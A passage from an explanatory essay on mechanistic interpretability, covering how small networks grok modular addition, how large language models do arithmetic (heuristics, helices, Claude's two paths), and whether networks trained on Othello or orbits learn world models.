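Researchers can still rule out particular kinds of theory. Yellott's textures count against every theory of texture that uses only second-order statistics, including those nobody has thought of yet. In 1957 Chomsky made a similar argument against grammars that can keep track of only a fixed number of possibilities. English lets speakers put one "if … then" sentence inside another without limit, so a grammar of this kind cannot always keep track of how many remain unfinished. Lillicrap and Kording hope to prove that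 trained networks have no short description, and such a proof is most realistic if it is limited to particular kinds of description.

Good predictions don't prove a clean theory correct either. The Julesz conjecture passed many tests in the 1970s but was wrong, as Marr had suspected.

Researchers can, however, compare the theories they already have by adding the length of each rule to the length of its list of exceptions. Suppose a spelling rule chooses between "ie" and "ei" in 10,000 words. Listing the right answer for each word takes 10,000 bits. If stating the rule takes 200 bits and identifying each exception takes about 13.3 bits, a rule with 300 exceptions takes about 4,200 bits. With more than 737 exceptions, the plain list is shorter, though someone may still find a better rule.

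## What small trained networks show: the case of modular addition

Nobody knew beforehand whether texture, protein folding or grammar had a clean theory. To find out whether training can produce a clean procedure, researchers have therefore chosen addition on a clock face, a task whose short rule everyone knows. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because 10 + 5 = 15 and the clock starts again at 12. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12, and it works the same way on a clock with any number of hours. A network that gets every sum right might still have memorized the totals, as the shop assistant does, so researchers have to look inside it.

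### Grokking

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks could answer every training example in tasks like this one, fail on new examples for a long time, and then fairly suddenly get those right too. They called this grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, analysed one such network that added numbers modulo 113. It was a one-layer transformer, a much smaller version of the kind of network used in today's language models. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums, going through the whole training set in each round, and tested it on the rest. The network had memorised the training sums after about 1,400 rounds but did badly on new ones until around round 10,000.

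The researchers also applied weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step. Their networks never grokked without this or another suitable form of regularisation (a pressure against complicated solutions). Networks trained on at least 60 per cent of the sums could handle new ones almost immediately, but those trained on 10 or 20 per cent still couldn't after 40,000 rounds. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising more examples takes more weight, while a general method takes the same amount however many examples there are.

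*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) likewise divides the network into memorising and generalising circuits, and conjectures that only these two families matter for the error. Once the network can calculate, its memorised totals are redundant rules. Sloman argued for keeping such rules because they save search. But in this network, calculating an answer takes one pass, the same as recalling it, so the memorised totals save no search and weight decay removes them.

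### How the network adds

The network that Nanda and colleagues examined turns numbers into angles. For each input a, it stores a position on a circle:

(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number called the frequency

It then adds the angles of the two inputs by using the trigonometric identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

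Finally, it gives each possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the right answer gets the highest score.

On an ordinary clock each hour is 30°, so 10 sits at 300° and 5 at 150°. The first identity gives the cosine of their sum as 0.5 × (−0.866) − (−0.866) × 0.5 = 0, and the second gives the sine as (−0.866) × (−0.866) + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1. A cosine of 0 and a sine of 1 mean an angle of 90°, or three o'clock. So 3 scores 1, 2 and 4 each score 0.866, and 9, on the opposite side, scores −1.

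Modulo 113, the hours are so close together that the lowest frequency gives the right answer a score of 1 and its neighbours 0.9985, a margin of only about 0.0015. Other single frequencies do no better, because they just arrange the same numbers around the circle in a different order. At frequency 14, for example, each number is 14 places on from the one before. A number 8 higher than the right answer is then 112 places on, one short of a full turn, and becomes the wrong answer with the highest score.

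The network solves this by adding the scores from several circles. Nanda and colleagues found that it used frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The table shows the result when all five count equally, which was only roughly true of the network.

| Distance of an answer from the right one | Score from frequency 14 | From 14 and 35 | From all five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 0.998 | 0.01 | 1.40 |
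| 16 | 0.994 | 1.96 | 2.59 |

Frequency 35 puts the rival at distance 8 on the far side of the circle and nearly cancels its score. The rival at distance 16 still scores high at this frequency, but the other frequencies reduce its score relative to the right answer's. With all five in use, it is the highest-scoring rival, and the right answer beats it by a margin of 2.41, about 1,600 times as large as before. A network could get the same margin from one frequency by multiplying the scores by 1,600, but that would take much larger weights, which weight decay discourages. The five circles follow one formula, and using several gives a large margin without such large weights, though they may look like the kind of untidy duplication that Ramachandran expected of evolution.

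### Evidence that the network works this way

The network scores every possible answer to every sum, giving about 1.4 million scores. Five waves, one for each frequency, weighted and added together, account for 95 per cent of the variation in these scores. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the network's scores with this total, the error on new sums fell to a fifth of its original value, so the remaining 5 per cent of the variation seems to be mostly noise.

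Ablation led to the same conclusion. Removing any of the five frequencies greatly increased the error, whereas removing any of the other 51 did no harm. Removing everything in the neurons' output that carried the five waves raised the error to 5.27, worse than the 4.7 the network would get by rating all 113 answers equally likely.

This is a short description of the procedure inside the network, not just of its task. Naming five of the 56 frequencies takes 22 bits. Specifying their weights would take a few dozen more, and the formulas would add to that. A list of the answers to all the sums would take about 87,000 bits.

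Nanda and colleagues used the five frequencies to track how the network shifted during training from memorizing answers to calculating them. They measured how well the network did on the training sums without these frequencies, and how well it did with only these frequencies.

| Rounds of training | Error on new sums | Training error without the five frequencies | Error with only the five frequencies |
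|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,400 | high | falls | high |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | high | rises | starts to fall |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | falls suddenly | levels off | keeps falling |

In the middle period, the network's answers to the training sums hardly changed, but it increasingly relied on calculation to produce them. Its performance on new sums jumped only later, after thousands of rounds of gradual change, as weight decay removed the memorised totals. But these measures don't predict when a network will grok, because the researchers had to know which frequencies it would end up with.

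### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can add in another way. They gave the name Clock to the method described above. This method requires multiplying functions of the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the mechanism that sets how much weight each part of the input gets. When they fixed these weights so that both inputs always counted equally, the network learned a method they called the Pizza.

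The Pizza averages the two positions instead of adding their angles. The average of the points at ten and five o'clock lies inside the circle, in the direction of half past seven. Doubling 7.5 gives the sum, 15, which is three o'clock. All pairs with the same sum have their averages on one line through the centre, so the network only has to determine which line a point is closest to. The areas around these lines look like slices of pizza. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) distinguishes the methods by how they combine the two inputs, which is plain vector addition in the Pizza but requires products of the inputs in the Clock.

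The two methods give an answer c these scores:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor measures how far the average is from the centre. For 10 and 5 it is 0.26, so 3 still has the highest score, but that score is 0.26 instead of 1. For 1 and 7 it is zero, because these hours are opposite each other and their average is the centre of the clock, so every answer gets the same score.

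The network can double an angle without multiplying by using |cos t| − |sin t|, which is always within 0.17 of cos 2t. Its neurons pass on positive signals and block negative ones, so they can easily compute absolute values. The networks that Zhong and colleagues examined used more complicated versions of this trick.

The evidence for the Pizza was that, for single circles in the network with fixed attention, its formula accounted for about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with 75 per cent for the Clock formula. The weakness at opposite points also appeared. These networks added modulo 59, so no two numbers were exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs caused mistakes. With only one circle left, the network got 33 per cent of the sums right, and with three it got 91 per cent. The circles partly back each other up, because two numbers that are opposite on one circle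 are usually not opposite on the next.

Zhong and colleagues could move networks from one method to the other by gradually changing how freely the attention weights could vary, and some networks seemed to combine the two. But they had a clean account of only a minority of the networks that learned the task perfectly. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers that did so arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. In others the numbers lay along lines or more complicated curves, and Zhong and colleagues left these methods for later work. Some of the networks without clean circles may have used methods similar to the Clock or the Pizza, because a network counted as circular only if its main patterns were at least 99.5 per cent pure waves.

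### One method or several

Two years later, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argued that all these networks use the same method, an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. The exact theorem shows that a number can be identified from its remainders. If a number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7, it must be in the list 3, 10, 17 and so on. If it also leaves 10 when divided by 13, it must be in the list 10, 23, 36 and so on, and only 10 is in both lists.

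A neuron that responds to one frequency narrows down the answer in a similar way, though less sharply. It is active when the answer falls in a certain stretch of that frequency's circle. Each frequency puts different numbers next to each other, so the stretches for several frequencies have few answers in common. McCracken and colleagues report that this description fits transformers and simpler networks with one to four layers.

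This description leaves so much open, including the choice between Clock and Pizza, that it could fit many networks for that reason alone. But it also yields a numerical prediction. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies a network needs to separate the right answer clearly from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. Their formula implies that, modulo 113, six frequencies chosen at random have at least a 90 per cent chance of making the right answer score higher than every other answer by a tenth of the maximum score. For a modulus 100 times as large, nine frequencies are enough for the same guarantee. When the researchers trained networks on moduli of very different sizes, the number of frequencies grew roughly logarithmically.

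Whether the Clock and the Pizza are the same algorithm depends on how much detail we count as part of an algorithm, which is the problem McClamrock found in Marr's middle level. A researcher can treat them as the same when explaining why the networks succeed, but has to distinguish them to predict which sums a damaged network will get wrong, because only the Pizza has trouble with opposite numbers.

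### What changes from run to run

The universality hypothesis holds that networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features and circuits. If it is true, researchers who have dissected one network have learned a lot about the others.

The evidence from modular addition is mixed. Nanda and colleagues repeated their main experiment four times with different random starting weights. Every network used the trigonometric method, but one used frequencies 2, 9, 19 and 31, another used 40, 44 and 53, and the other two used different sets again. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) has since traced the choice, in two-layer networks, to a competition between frequencies within each neuron. The outcome depends on how strong each frequency is at the start and how well its waves are aligned, and weight decay later removes the other frequencies. This selection rule is short,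 but working out which frequencies a network will use also requires knowing its random starting weights.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) looked for the same pattern in a wider family of tasks. In one task, the network had to work out the result of shuffling five objects one way and then another. There are 120 possible shuffles, and the order of the two shuffles matters. Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. Turning a clock hand also corresponds to a matrix, and Chughtai and colleagues showed that the trigonometric method is a special case of multiplying such matrices.

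The shuffles can be represented by matrices in several basic ways, and the networks differed in which they learned. In 50 runs, most learned two, but some learned more. They learned simpler ones more often, though not reliably. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that universality holds in a weak form, in which all the networks follow the same principles but differ somewhat arbitrarily in the details. Even that may be too strong, because McCracken and colleagues recount that Stander and others found a different mechanism, based on sorting the shuffles into sets, in networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions.

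### When the mess is in the analysis

*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the network it studied solves multiplication modulo 113 by turning it into addition, as people once did with tables of logarithms. The solution had seemed untidy because researchers who searched for waves found nearly all the frequencies present instead of a few. According to the paper, they had looked for the wrong waves.

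For a smaller example, the first six powers of 3 modulo 7 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 6 is the third power and 5 is the fifth, their product is the eighth power. The powers repeat after six, so the eighth power equals the second, which is 2. Direct multiplication gives the same answer, since 30 leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7. If the numbers are arranged around a circle in the order of their powers, multiplication becomes movement around the circle, like adding hours on a clock. Ordering the network's inputs in this way showed that it used only a few frequencies and that its neurons fell into clear groups.

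Researchers were able to find this shorter description because mathematicians had long known how to reorder the numbers. For most of what larger networks do, nobody has a list of promising reorderings to try.

Earlier theories also don't fully explain why training finds waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that these theories assumed waves were relevant from the start, and that training need not discover waves just because they are useful for addition. It instead tries to derive the waves from the statistics of the training examples.

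### The same method in more or fewer neurons

Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, asked what determines how many neurons carry out the calculation. They trained networks to add modulo 31 and measured the strength a_j of each neuron's outgoing connections. The effective number of neurons in a layer is then

(Σ a_j)² / Σ a_j²

If four neurons have strengths 1, 1, 0 and 0, the effective number is 2. If the strengths are 3, 1, 0 and 0, it is 1.6, because one neuron has three quarters of the total strength.

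With a standard training method, the effective number of neurons in the 256-neuron first layer was about 154. Some neurons received a learning signal too weak to offset weight decay, so their weights shrank. When Sager and colleagues rescaled the signals to the same size for every neuron, the effective number rose to 254. Both kinds of network used the trigonometric method, but rescaling lowered accuracy on new sums from 99.8 to 97.6 per cent. When the researchers switched a network to rescaled signals after it had grokked, it spread the calculation across nearly the whole layer and could still add.

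The choice has practical effects, as the table shows.

| | Standard training | Equal signals |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons removable, weakest first, with accuracy above 90% | 62% | 20% |
| Neurons lost, most damaging first, before accuracy fell below 50% | 23 | 61 |
| Rounds needed to learn subtraction afterwards | 640 | 1,540 |
| Rounds needed to learn multiplication afterwards | 1,800 | 1,940 |

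A new network needed 1,410 rounds to learn subtraction, so only the concentrated network benefited from having already learned addition. About two-thirds of its advantage over the other network came from the nearly unused neurons, which it could use for the new task. Neither network had an advantage in multiplication, which a new network learned in 1,200 rounds. That fits the finding that multiplication needs the numbers in a different order around the circle.

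The experiment means that researchers can't infer how complicated a task is from the number of neurons working on it. It also makes ablation harder to interpret, since removing one neuron may do more or less damage depending on the training method, even when the algorithm is the same. Sager and colleagues found a similar effect on the number of unused neurons in a small language model, but modular addition is the only task for which they checked that the algorithm stayed the same.

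### How far the case carries

Modular addition shows that training on examples can produce a clean procedure that nobody built in, so what a network learns need not be a long list of habits. But the task is unusually favourable to clean solutions. All 12,769 answers follow from one rule. The task involves nothing like the facts about clowns and balloons that Lillicrap and Kording thought would make any account of perception long. If someone changed the answers to 1,000 of the sums at random, a network that got everything right would have to store the exceptions as well as the rule. Listing those exceptions would take about 20,000 bits, far more than the trigonometric method itself.

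Researchers can also test a theory of this network on every possible input, which is impossible for a network that reads ordinary text. The main network has only about 227,000 weights, yet Nanda and colleagues still had to do a lot of work by hand to understand it. They warned that larger models use more and bigger circuits to do much harder tasks.

The clean result also depended on when the researchers examined the network. After 5,000 rounds of training, they would have found the trigonometric method half built, alongside thousands of memorised sums. Large language models also represent numbers partly as angles, but nobody has trained one on every sum it will meet and then kept training until weight decay removed the memorised answers.

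## How language models do arithmetic and represent a world

The modular-addition network was trained only on sums, whereas a language model is trained on text where arithmetic appears occasionally, in recipes, accounts and football reports. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that such a model does arithmetic by combining thousands of partial rules, which they call a "bag of heuristics", rather than by using a general procedure or memorised answers.

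They studied four models: GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, which have six to seven billion weights each, and Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B. None had extra training in arithmetic. All four read a number such as 226 as a single symbol rather than as three digits, so they couldn't add the digits in columns. Each problem used two whole numbers from 0 to 300 and one of the four basic operations.

### Finding the circuit

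The researchers first looked for the parts of Llama3-8B that do arithmetic. They gave the model a problem such as "226 − 68 =" and replaced the activity of one part with its activity during a different problem, such as "21 + 17 =". If the part mattered, the right answer (158) became less likely or the answer to the other problem (38) became more likely. They did this for each part, using 100 problems for each operation.

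Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which copy information from one place in the text to another, and a block of neurons that processes it. Only three heads were important for all four operations. One copied the first number to the end of the problem, one copied the operation, and one copied the second number. Neurons in the second half of the model then computed the answer. When the researchers held everything outside this circuit at its average activity, the circuit kept 96 per cent of the model's performance, measured by how strongly it favoured the right answer.

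About 200 neurons in each of 16 layers, or 1.5 per cent of each layer, were enough for each operation. Roughly 45 per cent of the neurons important for one operation were not important for the others, so the model doesn't have a single mechanism for all arithmetic.

### The rules in the bag

Nikankin and colleagues plotted when each of these neurons was active and sorted the patterns into five kinds.

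| Kind of rule | When the neuron is active |
|---|---|
| Range | One of the numbers, or the answer, is in a certain range, such as 150 to 180 |
| Remainder | One of the numbers, or the answer, leaves a certain remainder, as even numbers do when divided by 2 |
| Digit pattern | One of the numbers, or the answer, has certain digits, such as 1 in the hundreds and 2 in the units |
| Identical numbers | The two numbers are the same (in subtraction, such neurons can favour the answer 0) |
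| Several answers | The answer to a division is one of a few unrelated numbers, such as 4, 5 or 7 |

Each rule leaves many answers open, but together they can pick out one. Suppose one neuron makes answers from 150 to 180 more likely, another does the same for answers from 130 to 160, and a third for answers that end in 8. All three are active for 226 − 68, and 158 is the only answer that all three make more likely. The real model adds up the small effects of many more such neurons.

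A program matched 91 per cent of the 3,200 neurons for each operation to at least one rule, but the test was not very strict. A neuron passed if the rule covered at least 60 per cent of the problems that activated it most strongly. Half of all first numbers are even, so a neuron unrelated to the rule "the first number is even" would score about 50 per cent by chance. The researchers also drew up the list of rules by looking at the neurons, and acknowledged that people tend to find patterns they already have names for.

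Ablation, or silencing neurons, provided better evidence. When the researchers silenced all the neurons that followed one rule, accuracy on the problems it covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points from about 95 per cent, and accuracy on other problems fell less. The model still got most of the covered problems right because several unrelated rules support each answer. Silencing neurons from all the rules that applied to a problem reduced accuracy much more than silencing the same number from rules that didn't apply.

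The account explains less well why models make mistakes. Nikankin and colleagues expected the model to have too few rules for the problems it got wrong. But when they compared 50 right and 50 wrong answers, they found slightly more matching neurons for the wrong ones. The neurons supported the correct answer slightly less when the model was wrong, but this mostly redescribes the mistake.

The rules developed gradually. The researchers examined saved versions of Pythia-6.9B from training step 23,000, when it first did arithmetic reasonably well, to step 143,000. In the earlier versions, neurons that kept the same role until the end accounted for an average of 79 per cent of the rules' contribution. Silencing 25 relevant neurons in each layer brought accuracy close to zero at every stage. The researchers saw no sign of the change that Nanda and colleagues found in their small network, where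 a general method replaced memorised sums.

The bag of heuristics is much shorter than a full list of answers. There are 90,601 possible sums of two numbers from 0 to 300, and 3,200 neurons handle most of them in Llama3-8B, which got 97 per cent right. The heuristics are more like the shop assistant's rounding tricks than her remembered totals. But the bag is still much longer than the rule for addition. Nikankin and colleagues thought that making models better at arithmetic might require fundamental changes to their training or architecture.

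### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) examined two of the same models in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* and reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They tested GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B on the 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, and proposed that all three use the Clock method from modular addition.

The models represent a number partly by its position on a line and partly by its angles on several circles. A point that moves steadily along a line while it goes around a circle traces a helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a model's activity for the number a as

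helix(a) = C × [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with a cosine and a sine for each of T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

This list has nine entries, and the matrix C turns them into the activity of thousands of units. A circle with period T repeats every T numbers. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the one with period 10 gives the last digit. To add two numbers, the model adds their angles. The angles for 36 + 59 are as follows.

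| Circle | Angle of 36 | Angle of 59 | Angle of the sum | What it implies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 180° | 180° | odd |
| 5 | 72° | 288° | 0° | a multiple of 5 |
| 10 | 216° | 324° | 180° | ends in 5 |
| 100 | 129.6° | 212.4° | 342° | 95 or 195 |

The position on the line then rules out 195.

To test whether GPT-J uses this code, the researchers gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced its activity for that number with the helix's version of the right one. This raised the right answer's score by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they used the model's real activity for the right number. A polynomial with as many terms raised it by only 3.09. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no useful effect, so the formula's flexibility alone does not explain the helix's result.

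The helix captures only part of how GPT-J represents numbers. When the model multiplied by 1.5, the helix raised the right answer's score by 5.16 out of a possible 7.86. A general statistical summary of the model's activity, with the same number of dimensions, raised it by 6.65.

In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the two helices to the end of the problem. The neurons in layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into an answer. But Kantamneni and Tegmark couldn't isolate how the neurons combine the two helices. They suspect the neurons use the trigonometric identities that the Clock relies on, but say the Clock may be only one of several methods in use. The helix for the sum had less influence in Llama3.1-8B than in the other two models.

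### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's own models, adds 36 and 59 using two paths at the same time. One estimates the size of the answer, and the other works out its last digit.

The first path adds something near 36 to something near 60 and gets a result near 92. The second path takes the last digits, 6 and 9, and looks up their sum in what amounts to a memorised table of one-digit sums, which gives an answer ending in 5. Numbers that end in 5 are ten apart, so a rough estimate is enough to choose between them. Here 95 is 3 away from the estimate and 85 is 7 away. An estimate of 89 would have been closer to 85, so a model that adds this way should sometimes be wrong by exactly ten.

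The table needs only 100 entries, one for each pair of last digits, while a list of all sums of two numbers below 100 would need 10,000. Claude also uses the table in text that doesn't look like arithmetic. When it completed a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, it had to add 36 to 1959 to get the year, 1995, and the entry for 6 and 9 became active. When the researchers replaced this entry with the one for 9 and 9, the model predicted 1998.

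When asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude described carrying the 1, the method taught in school. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic from explanations people had written, but had to develop its own way of doing it. Anthropic also warns that its tracing method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short texts, and that some of what it reveals may come from the tools rather than the model.

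### Whether the accounts conflict

A helix could supply the information that both of Claude's paths use. The circle of 10 gives the last digit, while the line and the circle of 100 give the size. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the circle of 10 but only 3.6° apart on the circle of 100, so a little noise would make the circle of 100 imprecise but still leave the last digit exact.

Many of the rules in the bag could also describe neurons that respond to parts of a helix. A neuron that favours answers ending in 8 responds to one stretch of the circle of 10, and a neuron that favours answers from 150 to 180 responds to a stretch of the line. Silencing either neuron would do most damage to the problems its rule covers, so the ablation results of Nikankin and colleagues are as consistent with a helix as with a bag of unrelated rules. In support of this connection, *Arithmetic in the Wild*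 (2026) reports that a small set of neurons does addition in a Llama model, and that these neurons fall into groups according to the periods of the circles.

The same paper tested whether the circles matter outside addition. The researchers located the circles using only addition problems, then changed the position of the model's internal state on them while it answered questions about cycles such as the months. This changed the answers, which is good evidence that the model uses one code for numbers in several tasks.

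Accounts still differ on how a model combines two numbers. The Clock uses a formula that treats every pair alike, while the table in Claude stores each pair of last digits separately. A mistake in the table's entry for 6 and 9 would affect every sum with those last digits, such as 16 + 29 and 76 + 19, and no others. Nothing in the formula would single out those sums. Both accounts could be right, since they come from research on different models.

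The helix's formula for a number takes one line, but nobody has found a similarly clean description of the neurons that use the helix. To describe the 4,587 most important neurons in GPT-J, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted an equation with 27 adjustable numbers to each. That makes about 124,000 numbers, and the result was still only about 75 per cent as accurate as the real neurons.

### Why models differ, and which ones researchers have examined

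The method a model learns may depend on how its designers divide numbers into symbols. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) trained networks on addition from scratch and found that this choice affected whether circles appeared. Suppose a model writes large numbers three digits at a time and adds 1,567 and 2,600. The last three digits of the answer, 167, are 567 + 600 minus 1,000. Each group of three digits is therefore a problem in addition modulo 1,000, which pushes the network towards circles. When the whole answer was a single symbol, several strategies worked, and whether the network developed circles varied with the training method.

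Finding circles in a model doesn't establish that it adds by rotating them. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* (2026) takes up the philosopher Saul Kripke's puzzle of how a finite number of correct sums could show that someone is adding, rather than following another rule that has agreed with addition so far. One experiment used Llama-3.2-1B after extra training in arithmetic. A simple classifier could read the last digit of each number in the problem from the model's activity at the point where it answers, but hardly ever the last digit of their sum. The classifier may have missed a more complicated code, and the model is smaller than the ones in which Kantamneni and Tegmark found the helix. Still, the result is some evidence against the Clock, which should produce the angle of the sum.

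*Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) extends the heuristic account beyond arithmetic, proposing that models use separate rules for numbers and for units. These rules can conflict, since 500 metres has a larger number than 3 kilometres but a smaller unit.

The table lists the models in which researchers examined addition.

| Source | Models | Finding |
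|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B | thousands of partial rules |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B, Llama3.1-8B | a helix, probably with the Clock |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Haiku | an estimate of size and an exact last digit |
| *Arithmetic in the Wild* | a Llama model | shared circles, with neurons grouped by period |
| *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge to Meaning* | Llama-3.2-1B with arithmetic training | last digits of the inputs but not of the sum |

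None of these is a leading model of 2026. The findings also concern sums that a model answers without writing out steps. A reasoning model can write out a calculation column by column, following the ordinary school algorithm even if it does each small step by lookup.

### The Othello network

Addition has a short rule, but a model of a world would need to keep track of many things at once. Researchers have studied a small world, the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A player captures a line of the opponent's discs by trapping it between two of their own. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves, without showing it the board or telling it the rules, and it learned to predict legal moves. The researchers could also work out from the network's internal activity which discs were on the board.

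Recovering the board at first took a fairly complicated classifier. Neel Nanda and others later found that a much simpler one could do it almost perfectly if it identified discs as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. As with multiplication modulo 113, the representation looked complicated until researchers described it in terms of the variables the network uses.

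An Othello network's representation of the board may be simple even if the way it computes that representation is not. Nikankin and colleagues cite other researchers who concluded in 2024 that such a network relies on many heuristics, which are independent rules that each deal with a small part of the board. Those researchers couldn't rule out that the network also had a single compact algorithm, but their best guess was that it had only the rules.

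A long list of local rules can still have a short description. In Othello, a move to an empty square is legal if a straight line from that square crosses one or more of the opponent's discs and then reaches one of the player's own. A person can apply this rule anywhere on the board. A network that has to check every square in a fixed number of steps may need a separate copy of the rule for each starting square, direction and length of line, which comes to 960 copies. If the network's rules are such copies, the list is long only because the network can't reuse one rule in different places. The list would be harder to shorten if the rules varied irregularly across the board.

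In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) studied the question by testing how networks learn something new. They gave each Othello board a random label of 0 or 1, trained a network on a few labelled games, and had it label others. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same board, so a network that represents games by their boards should give those games the same label.

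A transformer already trained to predict Othello moves scored 0.703 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One that started with random weights scored 0.708, so the earlier training hadn't helped. It did help the four other kinds of network in the study, but none of them scored above 0.69. Networks that did better on such tests also did better when they had to learn new facts about the board, such as which player had more discs.

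The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal next. When Vafa and colleagues trained one to draw the board, it often misplaced discs, but the incorrect board frequently had the same legal moves as the real one. This makes sense because the original training rewarded only predicting moves. The networks may therefore have a clean theory in Marr's sense, in which the task is to find the legal moves rather than to keep track of the board.

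The finding is consistent with the earlier work on reading the board from a network's activity. A network can contain information about the board and use it to choose legal moves without relying on it to learn an unrelated task.

### Orbits without gravity

Vafa and colleagues also asked whether a network could get from Kepler to Newton. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets as ellipses, which was enough to predict where they would go. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that acts between any two bodies:

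F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. The law also explains tides and falling apples.

The researchers simulated planets moving around suns and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. The training set contained 10 million sequences and 20 billion symbols. On new solar systems, the transformer's predictions accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position.

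They then gave the network some examples of the forces on planets and trained it to predict the rest. It did badly on our own solar system, even though it could predict the orbits. They repeated the test on a larger scale, with 10,000 solar systems, and used a program to find the equation that best described the network's predictions of how strong each force was. For five different samples of solar systems, the program found five different equations, all of them nonsense. One was

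F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

This makes the force independent of distance. When the researchers instead trained a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered Newton's law every time.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics rather than one law. The evidence that it had not learned Newton's law is strong, but the five equations are weaker evidence of what it had learned instead. An equation-finding program always returns a formula, so poor predictions alone may lead it to return a different one for each sample.

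The force test was also harder for the network than for the comparison model. A planet's mass, m₂, has almost no effect on its orbit, so the network may have had no good way to work it out from the positions it was given. That doesn't explain why three of the five equations left out distance, which can be worked out from the positions.

The network could have made its predictions without anything like a force. The simulation ignored the pull of planets on one another, so each planet kept to a regular path, and the network could see a long stretch of it. Continuing a curve was enough. A network that saw only the last two positions, a short time apart, would have had to use something closer to Newton's method:

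next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Gravity supplies the acceleration. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) investigates why the force did not appear, and connects what a transformer learns about the world with its inductive biases, which are its tendencies to favor some answers over others when the data allow several. Vafa and colleagues point out that in 2023 another group recovered the law of gravity from orbits, using a network with Newton's laws of motion built in. That network started with part of the theory, much as Waltz's program for line drawings started with a list of junctions.

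### Whether a bag of heuristics can generalise

In 2024, some interpretability researchers proposed that networks consist of simple local rules, an idea known as the heuristics hypothesis. They argued that networks can handle new cases because the output of some rules becomes the input of others, in combinations that never occurred in training. This contradicts the common assumption that a model that relies only on heuristics will fail on anything new.

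A shift cipher is a simple example of how this could work. The writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. A reader could memorise what every letter stands for under each of the 25 possible shifts, which would take 650 entries. Or they could learn 26 rules, such as "the letter before D is C", and apply them repeatedly to decode any shift, including ones they have never practised.

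In 2024, Akshara Prabhakar and colleagues tested GPT-4 on these ciphers, letting it write out its steps. It was generally less accurate with larger shifts, but it did unusually well with a shift of 13, the most common one on the internet. The result for 13 suggests memorisation. The general decline suggests a procedure in which each step can go wrong. If each step back through the alphabet were right 98 per cent of the time, a shift of 13 would succeed only 77 per cent of the time. In the discussion of the heuristics hypothesis, one side took the decline as evidence of real but unreliable reasoning. The other replied that a limited ability to chain heuristics would produce the same decline.

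That reply shows why critics consider the hypothesis empty. Because it doesn't limit the number of heuristics or how they combine, it fits any behaviour. Its main proponent conceded this, but argued that the hypothesis becomes testable with the added claim that breaking a network down into heuristics will let people understand it. A critic answered that this doesn't follow, because every logic gate in a computer is easy to understand, but a list of the gates and their connections wouldn't tell anyone what program was running.

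The critic suggested limiting how the rules can interact, to make the hypothesis more definite. For example, each rule might depend on fewer than five others and pass on no more than 30 bits of information. Researchers could then examine a network and find the hypothesis false. The bag-of-heuristics account of arithmetic can already be partly tested in this way, because it allows only five kinds of rule and neurons can fail to fit any of them, as 9 per cent of the important ones did.

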